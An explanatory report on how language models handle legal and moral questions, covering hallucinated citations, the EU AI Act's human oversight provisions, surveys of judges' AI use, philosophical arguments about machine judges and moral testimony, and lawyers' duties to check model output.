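# Language Models in Legal and Moral Reasoning: Their Limits and the Case for Human Oversight

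## What legal and moral reasoning ask of a language model

Large language models are computer systems that produce text in reply to text. The best-known products that run on them include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now ask these models legal and moral questions, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit, whether a contract clause would hold up in court, or whether to report a colleague. These questions are normative, meaning they concern what someone ought to do or what a rule requires, unlike questions of fact, such as when two parties signed a contract. How far to trust models with normative questions depends partly on how the models work and partly on what legal and moral reasoning involve.

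### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a large language model (a "model" in this report) in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that come next in a very large body of real text. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate well. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many products also use retrieval, which means they first search for documents and give them to the model so that it doesn't rely only on what it learned in training.

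The basic procedure does not check the answer against the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why models make errors even if their training text contains none. They compare producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Apart from small corrections, the share of wrong statements a model produces is at least twice the share it sorts wrongly. Sorting errors are rare in spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Legal sources are full of facts like birthdays, such as the year or page number of a court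 decision, which nobody can work out from general principles.

A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", and post-training could in principle teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often don't because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always answers outscores an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Presenting something invented, such as a court case or a quotation, as real is usually called hallucination. How often it happens varies with the model and the task.

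A language model describes an invented case in the same confident prose as a real one, because it produces both by the same procedure. A person who writes fluently about mortgage law has probably studied it, and readers seem to assume the same of models. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers over three rounds and recognised errors less well as the answers became more fluent and plausible. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which users could not verify the answers. They were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when the model printed its reasoning first or explained the answer afterwards.

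### A speeding fine, step by step

In an invented case, a woman drives her neighbour, who is bleeding heavily from a cut, to hospital at 48 miles an hour where the limit is 30. A camera records the car, and she contests the fine.

Whoever works on the case has to find the relevant legal authorities: the speed limit in the traffic code, the code's exemption for "emergency vehicles", and any earlier decisions about drivers in her position. They then have to interpret the exemption, deciding whether it covers a private car in an emergency or only vehicles such as ambulances. Next, they apply the law to the facts by asking how bad the bleeding was and whether an ambulance could have arrived in time. They also have to consider exceptions. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm when there was no lawful way to prevent it. Finally,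 someone decides the case and gives reasons that the driver can read and a higher court can examine.

Law students learn a shorter version of this sequence under the name IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists the steps as separate tasks for a model, with interpretation as a task of its own. Separating the steps is useful because a model can succeed at one and fail at the next. It also affects grading. In *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tests that lawyers and AI researchers built together, a legally trained expert gives two marks to each answer that applies a rule to facts. To earn the mark for correctness, an answer must not misstate the facts, the rule or the outcome, or contain a logical error. To earn the mark for analysis, it must include the inferences that lead from the facts to the result. An answer that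 recited the necessity defence, repeated the story of the drive and said that the woman wins might be correct but contain no analysis, because it did not discuss the ambulance.

In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, describes using an AI tool on a voting-rights trial he had presided over, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The tool found and summarised testimony within seconds, with links to the source. After publishing his own ruling on a set of claims, he asked the tool to draft findings and legal conclusions on one of them. It returned twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. The draft applied the same legal test he had, but he suspected that it did so only because the side favouring that test had filed more briefs. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and had no legal database, so the draft's padding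 and vagueness are weak evidence about current systems. The problem with the legal test is more relevant to them, because a reader who sees only a correct result can't tell whether it was reached for a bad reason.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. The speed limit of 30 is a rule, which fixes the outcome in advance, so a camera can apply it. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard, which leaves the outcome to judgment in the circumstances. Handing the rules to machines and keeping the standards for people requires knowing beforehand which cases will stay simple. The speeding case was simple enough for a camera until the neighbour's injury had to be considered.

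### The same drive as a moral question

Suppose instead that the woman, before setting off, asks a chatbot whether she ought to speed. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide what a good answer requires into four abilities. The first is identifying the morally relevant facts, which here include the bleeding and the school on the way. The second is turning those facts into considerations, so that "there is a school" becomes "speeding puts at risk children who have no say in it". The third is weighing considerations that conflict, with or without the help of a principle. The fourth is giving a recommendation that fits the weighing. The chatbot would fail at this last step if its analysis put the children first but it then advised her to drive as fast as possible.

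*Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses a similar division and adds the ability to notice what information is missing, such as how long an ambulance would take. It also criticises the usual tests for presenting dilemmas in which the relevant features already stand out, whereas in real life they are mixed with many irrelevant details.

The difficulty may go deeper than test design, because a system has to settle which features matter before it can apply any norm. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, current approaches offer no general method for doing this. There is also no single computational account of how people do it. Tests therefore cover the features their designers thought of. For example, if the designers of a speeding dilemma overlooked a nearby school, an answer that left it out would still get full marks.

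Law has a way to settle disputes that ethics lacks. Legal texts bind a court, and a judge's decision is final once any appeals are over. In ethics, nobody has the authority to settle a moral question, and people who reason carefully about the same facts still disagree.

### Why code and arithmetic are different

Software can test code and check arithmetic. Developers use this in post-training, where the model attempts a problem, software checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, concludes that this works well where a known right answer exists but fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, where no program can verify correctness. The substitute is often a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, which a person or another model uses to score the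 output. Rubrics extend training and testing to open questions, but whoever writes the list has to judge what makes an answer good.

Legal work falls on both sides of this divide. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) count tasks such as sorting requests for advice by area of law as easy, because a clear answer usually exists and the system has the relevant information. A legal filing, by contrast, has no single correct form, and competent lawyers disagree about strategy. They warn that the tasks that would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, and therefore the most likely to attract exaggerated claims. The boundary is blurry. Even the seemingly clerical task of blacking out confidential passages can be disputed. In the American case *Kaiser Aluminum Warrick v. US Magnesium*, the parties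 fought over how much to hide until the court ordered some of it restored. Many legal questions also have one right answer, such as the last day for filing an appeal, and much of software design is a matter of taste. The contrast is therefore one of degree, though the disputes that reach court are probably more likely to lack a clear answer.

Feedback is slower too. A broken program often fails within seconds, but a wrong judgment can stand for years before an appeal corrects it, and many losing parties never appeal. Someone who follows bad moral advice may never find out that it was bad, because they never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

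A model's error often harms someone other than the person who used the model. A court order can take away a person's money, home or liberty, and the state enforces it. Even errors in supposedly easy tasks can do this kind of harm. Kapoor and colleagues point to asylum applications that can fail because of machine translation errors.

### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight covers any arrangement in which a person can check, change or refuse a model's output before or after it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a model issues speeding fines. If a clerk must sign each fine before it goes out, the clerk is a gate, and no fine goes out without a signature. The clerk is a switch if the fines go out automatically unless the clerk cancels them within a day.

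People can also oversee a system less directly, by auditing last month's fines and adjusting it, or by setting limits beforehand, such as ruling out automatic fines on the road to the hospital. Baum and Laux treat both as forms of correction, although neither involves reviewing a particular fine before it takes effect.

A gate, such as a required signature, does little to ensure that the clerk considers the output, since a clerk can sign forty forms an hour without reading them. For oversight to be effective, the person also needs the ability, information and authority to intervene. Checking is more demanding because the person must compare the output with sources or with their own analysis, for example by opening the traffic code or looking at the photograph. A persistent obstacle to checking is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

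A reserved decision is one that only a person may make, whatever help a model gives beforehand. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both this idea and the weaker one of human oversight. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For courts, *Recital 61* adds that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the reading of an EU law but creates no duty by itself. A judge who uses such a tool could also become its official overseer, reviewing each output and then overriding, disregarding or deferring to it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines this arrangement.

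The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* follow the steps of legal reasoning fairly closely. Tools that analyse the facts of a case to select precedents, or that draft judgments, count as high-risk, while keyword search of a case database and transcription of hearings do not. None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone systems.

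### How far people already use models

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), by a Northwestern University team working with Judge Rodriguez, gives the most careful figures on judges' use of AI. In December 2025, the team emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in four kinds of court, and 112 (22.3%) responded. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them.

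The reported margin of error is 9 percentage points either way, which covers chance in sampling but not the larger problem of who chose to reply. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use it may have been reluctant to admit it. The share for the whole sample would be about 14% if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used these tools, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the result depends on the missing answers. Some replies were also inconsistent. When asked what they use AI for, 51% ticked a box saying that they don't use it in their work, but fifteen of these judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Only six appeals judges replied, and the study didn't include state judges, who make up most of the American bench. It is fair to conclude that many federal judges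 had tried these tools by the end of 2025, but the exact share is much less certain.

Regular use looks more common among younger lawyers. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reports that just over half of that year's graduates regularly use AI at work. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts use for any purpose at about half of American adults, up from a third in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a British survey of 3,287 people that covered use for legal help. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233, or roughly one in six, had consulted a chatbot about it. JUSTICE recruited respondents through an online panel, so the figure may be a little high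 for the country as a whole. Many of the problems concerned housing, employment, debt and family law.

People disagree about how much legal and moral decisions should rely on language models. Some hold that these decisions belong to people in principle, however good the models become. Others would let models assist as long as people check their output. Still others think people should rely on models more than they do now, including for some of the judgments so far left to humans.

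## The view that legal and moral decisions belong to people

Some lawyers and philosophers hold that a court shouldn't let a model decide a case even if the model never erred. In the speeding case, such a model would find every relevant authority, give the neighbour's bleeding its proper weight, and reach the outcome that the best judge would reach. Most objections to machine judging wouldn't apply to it, because most of them concern mistakes. These lawyers and philosophers object because they think legal judgment is reserved for people, however much models improve.

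### The "hard" problem

Joseph Avery, who teaches business law and psychology at the University of Miami, gave this view its current vocabulary in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). He calls accuracy, bias, transparency and privacy "easy" problems because people can picture what solving them would involve, even if the work is difficult. If a court can't see how a system reached its output, for example, it can demand logs, audits and technical explanations. Bias is harder to resolve, because improving one measure of fairness can worsen another, but a legislature could still choose which measure it wants. The "hard" problem is whether law made by a machine would bind people as law does, even if every word matched what a human judge would have written. Avery borrows the terms from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used them to distinguish the question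 of how the mind works from the question of why conscious experience exists.

Avery observes that people care about the result of surgery or share trading, not about who or what produced it. Law may be different if its authority depends partly on how people make it. He looks at how people respond to law because he doesn't want to settle the matter by defining law as a human practice. He imagines two identical apples, one of which strikes whoever picks it up as neither edible nor worth keeping. He suggests that an object that fails to produce the normal response to an apple may not be an apple. A ruling that nobody felt inclined to respect might likewise fail to be law.

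The apple analogy is weaker than it looks. If the second apple fed whoever ate it, the sensible conclusion would be that people had misjudged a good apple. Legitimacy can mean that people accept a decision as binding or that they have good reason to, and the analogy illustrates only the first sense. Surveys can also measure whether people accept a machine's ruling, but whether they have good reason to refuse it is a matter for argument.

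### Law as something people do together

One argument starts from the premise that law gets its authority from people working out in public how they will live together. A model doesn't take part in that process as someone who will live under the result. A model's ruling therefore lacks the authority of law, however good its content.

Avery traces the idea back to Aristotle, who thought a good citizen must know both how to rule and how to be ruled. Its best-known modern defender is Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a legal norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion. Avery adds that words such as "justice" and "democracy" have no settled meaning, and that their meanings develop because people keep arguing about them. If models wrote the judgments, that argument might continue without the people it concerns. For individual cases, he relies on the law professor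 Frank Pasquale, who thinks due process requires a person to hear the parties and respond to them in good faith. In Avery's own example, which resembles the speeding case, a woman contests a fine and a system correctly applies the rules to her statement. He thinks the hearing should also have given her someone who listens and takes responsibility for the answer.

Part of what people expect from a hearing can be tested. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) start from the principle that a judge must hear both sides. They infer that a judge must be open to persuasion by either side but must not simply follow the more skilful advocate. To see how models handle this tension, they gave them arguments of varying quality for each side of 15 appeal cases on which the judges had disagreed. A model could in principle do well on such a test,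 and anyone who still denied that it had heard the parties would have to argue that responding to arguments in the right way is not enough to count as listening to them.

Legal positivists, who hold that a law's validity depends on its source and not on its merits, can reply that a machine's ruling is law if the legislature has authorised the machine. Avery answers that this settles whether the ruling is valid but leaves open whether it is legitimate. The positivist can respond that if a parliament debated for a year before letting a model decide parking appeals, every ruling would have the support of public deliberation. Avery's argument is most convincing for rulings that make new law, and much less so for routine fines, which receive little deliberation now.

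This view also allows people to get help from language models. Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in London, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew and had put the summary in a judgment. He had been about to write the same paragraph himself, so the public does not seem to have lost any human deliberation.

### Judging from a moral standpoint

Another argument starts from cases that legal rules don't settle, such as whether the exemption for "emergency vehicles" covers a neighbour's car. In these cases the judge has to make a moral judgment. According to the law professor Joshua Davis, whose account Avery follows, this takes a conscious being with a point of view, who can treat reasons as her own and accept criticism for acting on them. Models have no point of view, so their output in these cases only resembles judgment.

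People usually support the claim about models with a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person sends out replies that native speakers can't tell from their own, but understands none of them. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols by rules, which is all a computer does, isn't enough for understanding. Critics reply that the person is only one part of the room, and that understanding might belong to the room as a whole.

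Daniel Dennett raised the more radical objection that if human consciousness is itself a kind of illusion, lacking it may not disqualify a machine. Avery responds that people at least live inside the illusion and accept praise and blame, whereas AI systems, in his experience, don't claim to. This reply is weak because what a model claims depends heavily on how its developers trained it. Avery also accepts that a machine could be conscious without anyone realising it.

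So the argument depends on a fact about consciousness that nobody knows how to establish. Even if Davis is right about it, the conclusion covers only cases that need moral judgment. A machine could still decide cases that a rule plainly settles, though defenders of judicial discretion would say there are fewer of these than people suppose. The argument is also compatible with machines assisting judges. A judge who reads a model's draft, tests its reasons and comes to agree with them holds those reasons as her own, just as she may hold reasons she first heard from a barrister.

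### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from answerability holds that whoever uses the state's force against a person must be able to answer for it. When a judge imprisons the wrong person, newspapers can criticise her, a higher court can reverse her and, in a bad enough case, she can lose her post. A model has no job or reputation to lose and can't take responsibility for anything, so on this view it must not decide. Two American scholars, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, add that equality in a democracy requires whoever passes judgment to be liable to judgment too, as a judge who hears a speeding case is when she drives.

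In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues that debates about machine judges concentrate on outputs, such as whether the decisions conform to the law, and neglect the process that leads to them. He values that process for its explainability, its answerability and the reciprocity between the person judging and the person judged. He considers the loss of these qualities a potential drawback, but doesn't conclude that machines may never replace judges. This leaves open that a fast and cheap decision might sometimes be worth the loss.

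A ban is especially hard to reconcile with the use of law clerks, who research cases and often draft opinions for judges. The losing party can't hold the clerk to account, yet people treat the ruling as the judge's because she adopted it. If adoption is enough for a clerk's draft, it should be enough for a model's. Clerks do have legal training and professional duties, but these mainly affect how far the judge can trust the draft, which is an "easy" problem. To be answerable, the judge must be able to defend what she signs. If she can't explain why the driver's necessity defence failed, the driver can blame the judge but can't get an explanation from anyone.

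### Reasons from a person

The driver might also say that she is owed an explanation of why she lost. On this argument, giving reasons is something one person does for another, and it treats the listener as someone who has her own view and could be convinced. A model's output may have the form of reasons, but no person offers them to her, so a ruling by a model does not give her the explanation she is owed.

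A human signature can hide how little of the reasoning a person did. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. A model analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee signs the decision if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The claimant gets reasons signed by a person, but the model supplied the analysis and the referee had only a few minutes to adopt it. Anyone who thinks reasons must come from a person should object to this almost as much as to full automation. A judge who spends a day working through a draft is in a different position, whether a clerk or a model wrote it.

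European law comes close to giving people a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that courts may not use a computed risk score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

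Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for such a right. He doubts that it protects participation, since most defendants take part through lawyers and may find court proceedings about as hard to understand as an algorithm. A machine may even protect dignity better, because a hurried official can take a dislike to a claimant or discuss her failings in front of strangers, and some people would prefer to avoid that. If the only remaining reason is a wish to talk to a human, Huq suspects that this may be little more than an aesthetic preference.

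Huq takes reason-giving more seriously, and he starts with the best example against his own view. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to human review would help people like her, but Huq points out that people with bad claims would use it too. Reviewers can't easily tell the two groups apart, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the claim. Reviewers also add errors of their own. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, in some places almost doubling. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

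This is a strong case about error and cost, but it only partly answers the principled view. Huq writes about predictive tools for high-volume decisions such as bail and welfare, and he sets aside much of what courts decide at trial. He even accepts that a person might legitimately complain if an algorithm decided a normative question, because the method would be wrong for the task. He could safely concede this in 2020, when the tools he discussed mostly found correlations in past data. The mismatch is much less obvious now that language models write arguments about what people ought to do.

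Those who would let machines decide usually appeal to results. Eugene Volokh, for example, argues that a machine judge need only do as well as a human one. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the reasoning that machines should make decisions because humans make them badly. They say that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that this right has failed, whether it was meant to secure accuracy or dignity. He proposes that the law protect people's agency by further means, rather than rely on a human in the loop alone.

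### How people regard machine-made decisions

Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers justifying new human rights have relied on broad political support as well as on moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Public opinion therefore affects whether a right to a human decision will spread, even if it can't show that the right is justified.

*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) relies mainly on evidence of how the public reacts. Avery ran a survey and two experiments, one on court rulings and one on statutes. In the court experiment, participants read about a dispute over the use of a public park. The ruling's text was the same in every version, but the judges either worked alone, used AI for research, or approved an opinion that AI had researched and written. When AI did both tasks, participants gave the ruling less moral authority, thought it less able to shape moral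 beliefs, and saw it as a weaker sign of what society accepts. Using AI for research alone produced a smaller drop. The experiment on statutes showed the same pattern. In his 2026 essay, Avery acknowledges that the studies are few, with modest samples from a limited range of places.

The drop for research matters most here because it would mean that even assistance reduces a court's authority. Avery uses it to answer the comparison with law clerks. But *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, a large experiment in Kenya, found no such drop. Its 2,246 participants matched the population by age, gender and region. Each read four short cases, including one about a man who breaks a rule by riding a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack. The court relied on research by either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program", and participants rated the legitimacy of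 its decision from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. The data were about 25 times more probable if the kind of assistant made no difference than if it did. By comparison, rulings that followed the rule's purpose averaged 3.59, and rulings that followed its letter averaged 3.40.

The two results may be compatible. Kenya has a backlog of around half a million cases, so people there may be more willing to accept help for judges. "A special computer program" may also sound more like a search tool than a chatbot, and people can rate a decision as legitimate without granting it moral authority. Still, the Kenyan study is large and nationally representative, and its prediction was preregistered. It leaves little support for the idea that people everywhere respect a ruling less because software helped with the research.

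Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked American participants to rate the fairness of fictional proceedings in which a man is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and by a process that was easy or hard to follow. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, although the stories presented both kinds of judge as highly competent. A hearing raised the ratings of both, even when the man spoke only to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm that offered a hearing or a clear decision could seem as fair as a human who offered neither.

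The three researchers also looked for beliefs that might explain the gap. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of it than doubts about whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. This analysis was exploratory, so it shouldn't carry much weight. If it is right, most of people's concerns about machine judges are among Avery's "easy" problems. Henning and Langenbach likewise report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

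In a follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and added a procedure in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Even when the person barely looked at the recommendation, this closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants and partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal review makes a flawed automated process look acceptable. These results are more uncomfortable for supporters of human judging, because people may respect a decision that lacks the answerability and reasons those supporters call for. That respect therefore can't settle whether the arguments from answerability and reason-giving are sound.

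Preferences may also shift as people get used to machines. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem sensible to the next generation, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* anticipates that people may come to demand decisions by AI. Attitudes already vary with the task. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistribution, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision maker, yet they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. None of these experiments followed the same people as they gained experience of machine judges, so the effect of familiarity is still speculative. If acceptance grew, Avery's apple argument would no longer be persuasive, because people would respond to machine-made law as they do to any other. Greater acceptance would not affect the argument from answerability, because the decisions of a model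 that everyone trusted would still not rest on reasons that a person held and could answer for.

### Taking a moral verdict on someone's word

The driver can ask a chatbot whether she ought to speed to the hospital and simply do what it tells her, with no court involved in the decision. Philosophers were debating this kind of reliance long before chatbots. They call it moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim because someone else has asserted it. People readily accept a friend's word for the time of a train, but believing that an act is wrong only because a friend said so seems odder, even if the friend is right.

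Alison Hills offers an influential explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her character Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but a friend she has reason to trust tells her it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, the ability to explain in her own words why it is wrong, draw that conclusion from the reasons, and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Hills argues that a good person acts for the reasons that make an act right. Someone can learn a verdict from testimony without grasping those reasons, so a person who could think the matter through usually shouldn't rely on testimony alone. If the chatbot told the driver only that she mustn't speed, she wouldn't know whether the answer would change on an empty road.

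Other philosophers see nothing generally wrong with relying on moral testimony. Karen Jones's *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999) describes a man in a housing cooperative who is bad at recognising sexism and racism, and who does well to trust the women who can. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) points out that decent people often ask for moral advice because they know their judgment is uncertain or biased. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that when someone else is more likely to be right, insisting on one's own judgment exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. The bleeding neighbour and the children near the school have a stake in whether the driver decides correctly, but little stake in her moral development.

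Enoch's argument seems stronger when the stakes are high and time is short. Hills's is stronger over a lifetime, because someone who always deferred would be helpless whenever advice was missing or bad. Her view also allows a lot of help. The driver can treat what she hears as advice to think through, and a chatbot that points out the school may improve her understanding. But she needs to follow the reasoning herself, because an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

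None of this favours advisers merely because they are human. Deferring to a priest or a professor of ethics leaves Eleanor with the same gap in understanding as deferring to a machine. Hills's argument supports deciding for oneself, whereas the legal arguments support a decision by another person, because nobody should judge her own case. The machine may differ from human advisers in the evidence for trusting it. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that we have no independent way to check a supposed moral expert's record, whereas we can check a forecaster's against the weather. The driver may at least have watched a friend deal with hard choices over the years and seen how they turned out. She would need some other reason to believe that a chatbot judges better than she does, and without one, Enoch's argument gives her no reason to defer to it.

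## The view that models may assist but people must check them

Most courts, bar associations and legislators that have taken a position on language models are more permissive than those who would reserve legal judgment for people. They let lawyers and judges use a model as long as a named person checks its output and answers for the result. If the driver's lawyer files an argument that a model drafted, the lawyer signs it and takes the blame for any false statement of law in it. They require this mainly because models make mistakes, so the case for the requirement should weaken as models improve, while the arguments from legitimacy and answerability do not.

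### Why error leads to a duty to check

Suppose the driver's lawyer asks a model for decisions in which a court accepted a defence of necessity from a speeding motorist. The model may invent one, which could do harm because it reads just like the real cases.

Invented cases may be easier to catch than other mistakes. David Howorth, a director at Avvoka, which makes contract-drafting software, points out that anyone can check whether a cited rule exists. He is more concerned about a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal. The journalist Joanna Goodman, who quotes him in a 2026 article on AI in law firms, reports a related worry from Alex Smith of the software company iManage. An opponent in court has every reason to look for mistakes, but a mistake in a contract can go unnoticed until something goes wrong and the parties have to rely on the text.

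The harm can be serious and hard to reverse. A false authority can spread even after someone exposes it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent American case about invented citations, the judge attached one of the invented decisions to his 2023 ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added the invented decision's full text, with links to other invented cases, then removed it within a few days.

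The people harmed by these errors often have little ability to prevent them. The driver hired a lawyer because she doesn't know the law of necessity, so she can't tell a sound argument from a confident one. Because clients usually can't spot the errors, supporters of this view don't think it is enough to tell them that their lawyer used a model. They place the duty to check the model's work on whoever chose to use it and has the training to check it.

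The argument shows that someone should catch the errors, but a human check helps only if the checker catches a good share of them without taking too much time or money, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that. Much of the argument also applies to human assistants. Karen Jacks, the chief technology officer of the law firm Bird & Bird, told Goodman that supervision is part of the business of law with or without AI. Models differ partly because they let one person produce far more fluent text in an afternoon. A trainee who can't find a supporting case is also more likely than a model to admit it.

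### Thirty citations

Small error rates add up over a long document. If a filing has 30 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that none are false is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 0.74. About 26% of such filings would therefore contain at least one false citation.

Now suppose a checker catches 80% of the false citations. Each citation then has a 0.2% chance of being false and getting through. The chance that all 30 are sound rises to 0.998³⁰, or about 0.94, so about 6% of filings would still contain a false citation.

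That is a large improvement, but nearly sixty of every thousand such filings would still contain false citations. To reduce that share to 1%, the checker would have to catch about 97% of the errors. A model that got only one citation in 500 wrong would be as reliable without a checker as the 1% model is with one. Improving the checker or the model can thus achieve the same reliability, and choosing between them requires measuring error rates.

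Real errors probably cluster, because a model that invents one case on an obscure point is likely to invent another. Clustering would lower the share of filings that contain any false citations but raise the number in each filing that does. It might also help the checker, who has good reason to recheck the whole filing after finding one false citation.

Human oversight catches a model's errors only if someone checks its output. In 2026 a judge in London's Insolvency and Companies Court criticised Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, for failing to supervise a junior associate who had used an AI tool the firm was piloting. When the judge queried a citation, the associate replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The chat transcript showed that the tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. The lawyers in charge of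 the case didn't know that the associate had used AI. The firm apologised and referred itself to its regulator.

Goodman considers this a failure of governance, not of technology, which seems only partly right. Checking the original source would have exposed the error, but the false explanation the associate used to defend it also came from the tool.

### What lawyers owe the court

In 2024, the American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most states have adopted in some form, addressed generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512*. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to be competent, protect clients' confidential information and supervise whoever helps them. How much of a tool's output a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities discipline lawyers under their own versions of the rules.

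In *Synthetic Thought*, Lawrence (2025) calls the opinion wide-ranging but necessarily shallow. The association's 2019 resolution adds that lawyers must understand how AI produces its results, but Lawrence finds it unclear what this requires. A lawyer could know exactly how a model predicts the next word and still not know whether a particular case exists. Lawrence also thinks that confidentiality may restrict lawyers' use of these tools more than any other rule. A lawyer who types a client's secrets into a public chatbot may breach confidentiality even if the answer is perfect, and checking the output can't undo the disclosure.

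Florida has written the duty to check into its court rules. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) made the change in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Since 15 June 2026, lawyers and people who represent themselves vouch, by signing a filing, that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After hearing from the signer, a court can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

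Signers vouch that a document has good grounds only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but the clause on citations has no such qualification. An honest mistake could therefore breach it, although the court can choose not to impose a sanction. Read literally, the clause doesn't cover a filing that cites a real case correctly but draws a conclusion the case doesn't support.

In a separate order, the Supreme Court of Florida barred the state's other courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI. Several local courts had done so, and the justices thought their reasons sound but wanted one rule for the whole state. Dropping disclosure requirements makes sense if the aim is accuracy, since an invented case does the same damage whether a person or a model invented it. New York's new rule, Part 161, applies to lawyers and parties who plan to use AI. Black (2026) explains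 in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* that they must understand what the technology can and can't do, and make sure that their filings are accurate and cite no fictitious authority.

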